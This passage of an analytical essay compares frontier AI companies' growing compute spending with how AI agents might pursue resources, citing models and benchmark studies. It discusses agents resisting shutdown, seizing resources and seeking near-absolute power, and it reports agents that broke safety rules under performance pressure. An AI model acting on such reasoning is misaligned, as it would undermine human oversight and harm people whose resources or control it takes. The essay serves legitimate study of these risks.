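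From then on, they could quadruple their compute only if the whole industry did. Because the price-performance of chips improves 1.49-fold a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, a little less than 1% of world output. At that rate, spending would pass $50 trillion in 2031, about half of today's world output, and exceed all of it the year after. Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing fourfold a year unless AI transforms the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop if compute grows more slowly, since even flat spending would keep adding more and better chips for years.

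Analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $777 billion in 2026, then $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But such forecasts have a poor record. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

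Compute spending could therefore be growing exponentially toward a distant stopping point, at a pace set by how quickly developers can raise money and builders can finish data centers. If Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled every year from its 2023 level, it would reach $100 billion a year after about four years and $1 trillion after less than six. Until it reached $100 billion, its growth would look the same whether the company meant to stop there, at $1 trillion or never.

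Limits on money and construction also weaken the earlier objection that investors wouldn't have left a developer spending so far below its stopping point for years. Nobody could have proved in 2023 that $100 billion of compute would pay off, and the data centers to spend it on didn't exist. Even in 2026, most of Anthropic's lenders wanted a larger company to back the loan.

The limit on spending must also have changed over time. Chip rental prices didn't reach their low until February 2026, so a shortage of chips probably wasn't what held developers back before then. A lack of money or doubt about demand is a more likely reason. Later in 2026, money was easier to find than capacity.

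In all these episodes, something outside the company limited its compute. A developer would reveal its own stopping point only if it declined to buy more compute when money was cheap and spare chips were available. No leading developer has clearly been in that position so far.

### The companies that are missing from the sample

The record also leaves out most companies that chose not to multiply their spending. A company counts as a frontier developer because it trains the most capable models, which takes enormous amounts of compute. Companies that held back dropped out of the group, so unsurprisingly its remaining members all multiplied their spending.

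Suppose 100 companies start with equal amounts of compute. Ten of them multiply it fivefold every year, and the other 90 only double it. After five years, each of the ten has about 3,100 times its original compute, and each of the others has 32 times. Someone who studied only the five with the most compute would conclude that companies with these returns always choose the faster rate, even though 90 of the 100 chose the slower one.

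The standard fivefold figure for growth in training compute has a similar problem. It follows the largest runs, whoever makes them, so it doesn't show when individual developers paused or fell back. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but the trend continued because xAI's Grok 4 set a new record. The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute.

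Selection affects how far the case extends beyond these companies more than it affects the choice among the four explanations. Developers could have survived because their leaders wanted compute without limit, because they found paying customers early, or because they were determined to keep up with their rivals. In each case, the survivors would be unusual, so their behavior would not show what a typical company with logarithmic returns would do.

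Holding back a little on compute doesn't seem to have ruined Anthropic. Amodei, who had warned that buying too much compute could bankrupt a developer, said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". The journalist Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. Anthropic had to limit its customers' usage and rent expensive capacity at short notice, but by the third quarter its revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's. However, it was still multiplying its compute spending about fourfold a year, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that stopped doing so.

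## Whether an AI agent would behave as the companies do

A frontier developer buys compute with money from customers and investors while its rivals try to overtake it. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, may have no customers, investors or rivals.

### An agent with a theorem to prove

Suppose a client asks an agent to prove a theorem within 30 days. A proof is worth $1 million to the client, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. With $1,000 of compute, the agent has a 20% chance of success, and each doubling adds 5 percentage points, which are worth $50,000. *K*, the sum at which a buyer with logarithmic returns should stop spending, is therefore about $72,000. Spending that much gives the agent a 51% chance of finding a proof.

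A developer can sell an improved model and buy more compute with the proceeds, and its *K* rises as it gains customers. The agent has only one client, who will pay for the theorem once, so its best budget stays at $72,000. A developer that started with the same budget and quadrupled its spending every year, as Anthropic has, would be spending about $74 million a year after five years.

Without rivals, the agent also doesn't need to match anyone else's spending. The compute it needs depends only on how hard the theorem is. That would change if the client paid only for the first proof and another agent was also working on one.

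Without investors, the agent can spend only what it holds. If it holds $20,000, one more dollar of compute would return about $3.60, but it can't borrow against a proof it hasn't found. Anthropic's lenders, by contrast, supplied much of the money for its data centers before its revenue surged. The agent has good reason to ask its client for another $52,000, but no more than that.

All of this assumes that the agent treats the client's money as a cost. Logarithmic returns give an agent a reason to stop spending only if it values something besides its goal. A company's shareholders have other uses for money it doesn't spend, but an agent that cares only about the proof has none. It would spend all of a $10 million budget for an 86% chance of success, although the last $5 million would add only $50,000 of value for the client.

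### Why the deadline matters

The agent could also use its compute to earn money and buy more compute before starting on the theorem. Suppose this doubles its compute every *d* months, and that it can't work on the proof in the meantime. If the deadline is *T* months away and the agent spends the first *t* months expanding from compute *C*₀, the total work it can put into the proof is

*C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) × (*T* − *t*).

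This is greatest when *T* − *t* = *d*/ln 2, or about 1.44*d*, so the agent should expand until about 1.44 doubling times before the deadline and then work on the theorem.

If *d* is six months, roughly the doubling time of Anthropic's compute spending, the agent should switch from expanding its compute to working on the proof 8.7 months before the deadline. With only 30 days, it should start on the proof at once. With five years, it should expand for the first 51 months, which would multiply its compute by about 377. It could then put 54 times as much work into the proof as if it had started immediately, raising its chance of success by 29 percentage points. If it had no deadline and didn't mind waiting, it would always gain by expanding a little longer.

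This result doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. Any agent that benefits from more total compute would follow the same schedule, whatever its goal. But an agent that earned money this quickly would be running a business. It would need customers, it would probably attract competitors, and it might grow faster with outside funding, so it would have the same reasons to expand as the companies do.

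### When resources cost almost nothing

Under logarithmic returns, the best budget is the same whatever the price of compute, so the price greatly affects how much compute that budget buys. The table applies this to the 30-day theorem.

| Price of one chip-hour | Best amount of compute | Total cost | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 36,000 chip-hours | $72,000 | 51% |
| 20 cents | 361,000 chip-hours | $72,000 | 67% |
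| 2 cents | 3.6 million chip-hours | $72,000 | 84% |
| 0.2 cents | 32.8 million chip-hours | $66,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the agent stops buying compute because more can't raise its chance above 100%. An agent whose goal had no such maximum would keep buying as the price fell. At a billionth of today's price, the same $72,000 would pay for about four billion chips running for a year. Logarithmic returns alone would do little to limit an agent that could get resources this cheaply.

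Whether an agent would acquire another unit of a resource depends partly on everything it would give up to get it. If it could take resources instead of buying them, that would include the effort, the risk of being stopped and any weight it gave to the people it took them from.

The economist Joshua Gans modeled this kind of taking in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In the simplest version of his model, a stronger actor can seize everything a weaker one owns without giving up anything itself. An AI stronger than every human then takes everything, as long as it still gains something from one more unit. With logarithmic returns it always does, because the gain from another unit shrinks but never reaches zero.

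In a more realistic version, the AI has to use resources to become stronger. It stops when overpowering the next person would take more resources than that person owns. Gans measures both what the AI uses and what it gains in resources, so an AI with logarithmic returns stops at the same point as one that values every unit equally. Diminishing returns would make an AI more restrained only if expanding also meant giving up something it valued for other reasons.

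The agent may also face people who want to shut it down. If spending twice as much as they do gives it odds of 2 to 1, it never gains by spending more than a quarter of the prize's value, however much its opponents spend. An agent seeking a proof worth $1 million would have reason to spend at most $250,000 to avoid interruption. A modest goal therefore also limits what the agent would spend to avoid being shut down, again provided that it treats spending as a cost.

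### From a useful resource to a catastrophic pursuit

An agent that could get resources with little effort might still not seek them. Thorstad separates three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that a resource would be useful for many goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents would be likely to seek it. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

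Thorstad's distinction limits the conclusions that AI companies' spending can support, though his paper isn't about those companies. Compute has helped developers reach their goals, which supports Goal Realization. They have also pursued it very hard, which supports Goal Pursuit for the unusual companies that became frontier developers. Their spending provides almost no support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because they bought or leased their compute from willing sellers, and buying more chips doesn't make a company more likely to steal them.

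Thorstad argues that an agent would have to be very badly misaligned to go that far, either giving human disempowerment far too little weight or valuing its own goal so highly that nothing else mattered. Training can produce the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and language models understand human values much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused.

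One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested AI agents on 828 cases in simulated economic settings. Some agents broke safety rules without being asked to do anything unsafe, and some that complied at first began to break rules as the pressure to perform increased. These violations are far less serious than disempowering humanity, but they suggest that an agent's scruples may be less stable than Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank.

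Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who consider every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. They show that under most of these assignments, the agent does better by keeping more options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that the number of harmful assignments doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have that preference, even though we can imagine many worse ones.

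### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the view that agents would seek power. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Suppose one option would let an agent do everything that another would, and also shift the probabilities further in every direction. Tarsney proves that any agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximizes its expected value would choose the first option, and would accept at least some loss to get it.

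Extra compute could increase power in this sense if it made the agent better at whatever it tried to do, although Tarsney calls this a considerable idealization. The proof also doesn't establish how much the agent would pay. After spending $72,000, the agent in the theorem would still want more compute but wouldn't pay full price for it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and we often can't use Tarsney's argument to predict what an agent would choose in them. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two powers. It could rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one terrible would rule out the terrible one, which guarantees an excellent result. An agent that finds only one outcome good would raise that outcome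 to 25%, because ruling out a different one would raise it only to about 11%. Without knowing what the agent wants, we can't say which power is more useful to it.

The argument predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal, so most agents would find it tempting. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that can already expect a very good outcome and agents that would have to sacrifice a great deal to try. The theorem agent could easily fall under the first exception. If it already had a 99% chance of finding a proof, near-absolute power could add at most one percentage point.

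Tarsney isn't writing about companies either, and the argument is least predictive for frontier developers. They have strong rivals, they are far from absolute power, and money they spend on chips isn't available for anything else. Whether they keep growing or stop therefore neither confirms nor refutes the argument. An AI agent with a real chance of near-absolute power would face a choice that no developer has faced.

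Thorstad and Tarsney differ mainly over how much we can know about an agent's values. Tarsney considers the case where we know almost nothing about them. An aversion to seeking power is then no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general tendency to seek power remains. Thorstad thinks training on human text and in well-chosen environments makes some values much more likely than others. Tarsney accepts that this could be true of real AI agents.

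### Whether a company is a single actor

Both arguments concern an agent with a single set of goals, which a company may not have. A company's compute budget depends on what its leaders want, what investors will fund, what its staff will work on and what the law allows. Altman suspected that not everyone at OpenAI shared his indifference to how much the company spent.

A company's compute can therefore keep growing even if nobody involved wants an unlimited amount. A lender may want interest, a chip supplier another sale, and a researcher a bigger experiment. Together, these limited aims can produce growth that looks like the work of a single actor who would never stop. Disagreement can also slow a company down, since investors can refuse to put in more money and staff can leave. An agent with unified goals would lack both these pressures to grow and these checks.

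Meta comes closest to having one decision-maker, because Mark Zuckerberg controls it. It spent heavily even though it had a weaker commercial case than the cloud companies. That fits the idea that a leader with fewer checks will spend more on a personal goal, but one company is too small a sample to test it.

An AI could have internal conflicts too. In the last part of Gans's model, an AI that makes paperclips can gain power only by building another AI that specializes in gaining power. The specialist would take everything for itself, so the paperclip AI doesn't build it. This result assumes that the AI can't gain power by itself and can't build a helper that shares its goal. If it could run many copies of itself with the same goal, it could delegate more safely than a company, which has to rely on contracts, pay and law to align its employees' interests with its own.

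### How current agents spend what they are given

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) is the closest experimental test of logarithmic returns. Two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, harvested two goods over 100 steps, up to 10 units per step. The reward for each good grew with the logarithm of the total harvested, and the models lost points when the two totals differed by more than a little. The best strategy was to keep the totals roughly equal.

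Each model played ten times. Some runs went well throughout, but both models tended to end up harvesting one good and neglecting the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly, then put all 10 units into the same good from the eleventh step onward. It finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. Under the reward formula, that harvest earned about 254 points, compared with 337 for a balanced one. The penalty for imbalance was far larger. In the final step alone, the model gained less than one point from its harvest and lost 460 to the penalty.

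Runaway behavior was more obvious in a related task, where the models had to keep two quantities near a target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its intake until one quantity was more than 10,000 units too high. Both models did well when they had only one quantity to control.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations for these failures, which look like an open-ended appetite. One possible explanation is that the models were repeating their own recent actions. Both models are also small and old by current standards. Harvesting was free, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would stop buying a resource when it became too expensive.

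Newer models often stop before using all the resources available to them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 difficult engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks had no passing score, so an agent had to decide when its work was good enough. Each model tried every task eight times, and in 91% of attempts the agent submitted its final work before time ran out.

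| Model | Share of time limit used | Model cost per attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | $235 | 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | $52 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | $105 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | $76 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | $88 | 29% |

The score included no penalty for using time or money, so an agent trying to maximize its score had no reason to leave time unused. More time would probably have helped, since doubling the time limit on five tasks raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and Sol by 10 points, and both were still 50 points below the estimated ceiling.

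The Claude models used about the same share of their time limit whether it was long or short. If an agent stopped after six hours of an eight-hour limit because more work was no longer worthwhile, it should also stop after about six hours when given 12, rather than the nine that a constant share would imply. The time limit seems to have influenced these agents more than the value of another hour's work did.

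In research without a fixed score, some agents left even more of their budget unspent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents could check their spending at any time, and the researchers encouraged them to use what was left. According to the trade publication R&D World, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent $1,130 and $1,235. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The human authors rejected both papers. But a GPT-5.6 Sol agent with the same budget spent the full $3,000, so not all AI agents underspend.

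Other researchers have also seen agents stop too soon. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents trying to speed up a program for graphics chips repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, even though the researchers had prompted them to continue. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that restarting agents after they quit improved their results, mostly because the restarted agents used budget that earlier attempts had left unused. But more budget doesn't always help. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains typically leveled off after about nine hours, and the agents then used much of their extra compute on retries and similar experiments.

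Agents can also persist too long. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed recorded runs of five models in four settings and asked each model at each step how much more it would need to finish. Every model underestimated this amount more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged more than 70% of the tasks feasible after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

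An agent that both quits promising work and continues with hopeless work isn't judging very well whether the next dollar is worth spending, so we can infer little about its goals from its spending. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models running machine learning experiments also budgeted poorly. They put only 52% of their chip time into work they needed, spent 22% on unnecessary work and left the chips idle for the other 26%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate match between the number of tokens coding agents predicted they would use and the number they actually used.

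A better test of an agent's stopping point would offer it extra compute at several prices and let it spend any money it saved on something else useful. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers told a model, qwen-plus, what each of its tools cost and let it choose which to acquire for 67 tasks. The model didn't manage its purchases well under cost pressure, but the researchers tried only one model and one prompt.

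Two studies put agents in competition for goods. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), four models bid in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. People tend to bid too much in such auctions, but the models bid too little, by averages of $0.50 to $5.30. The gap shrank for all four models when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide when to drop out.

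*Cattle Trade* (2026) describes a much larger mistake in a game of bidding and bargaining. One AI player raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. The study suggests the player may not have noticed it had no competition, so removing an agent's rivals may not stop it from spending as if it had them.
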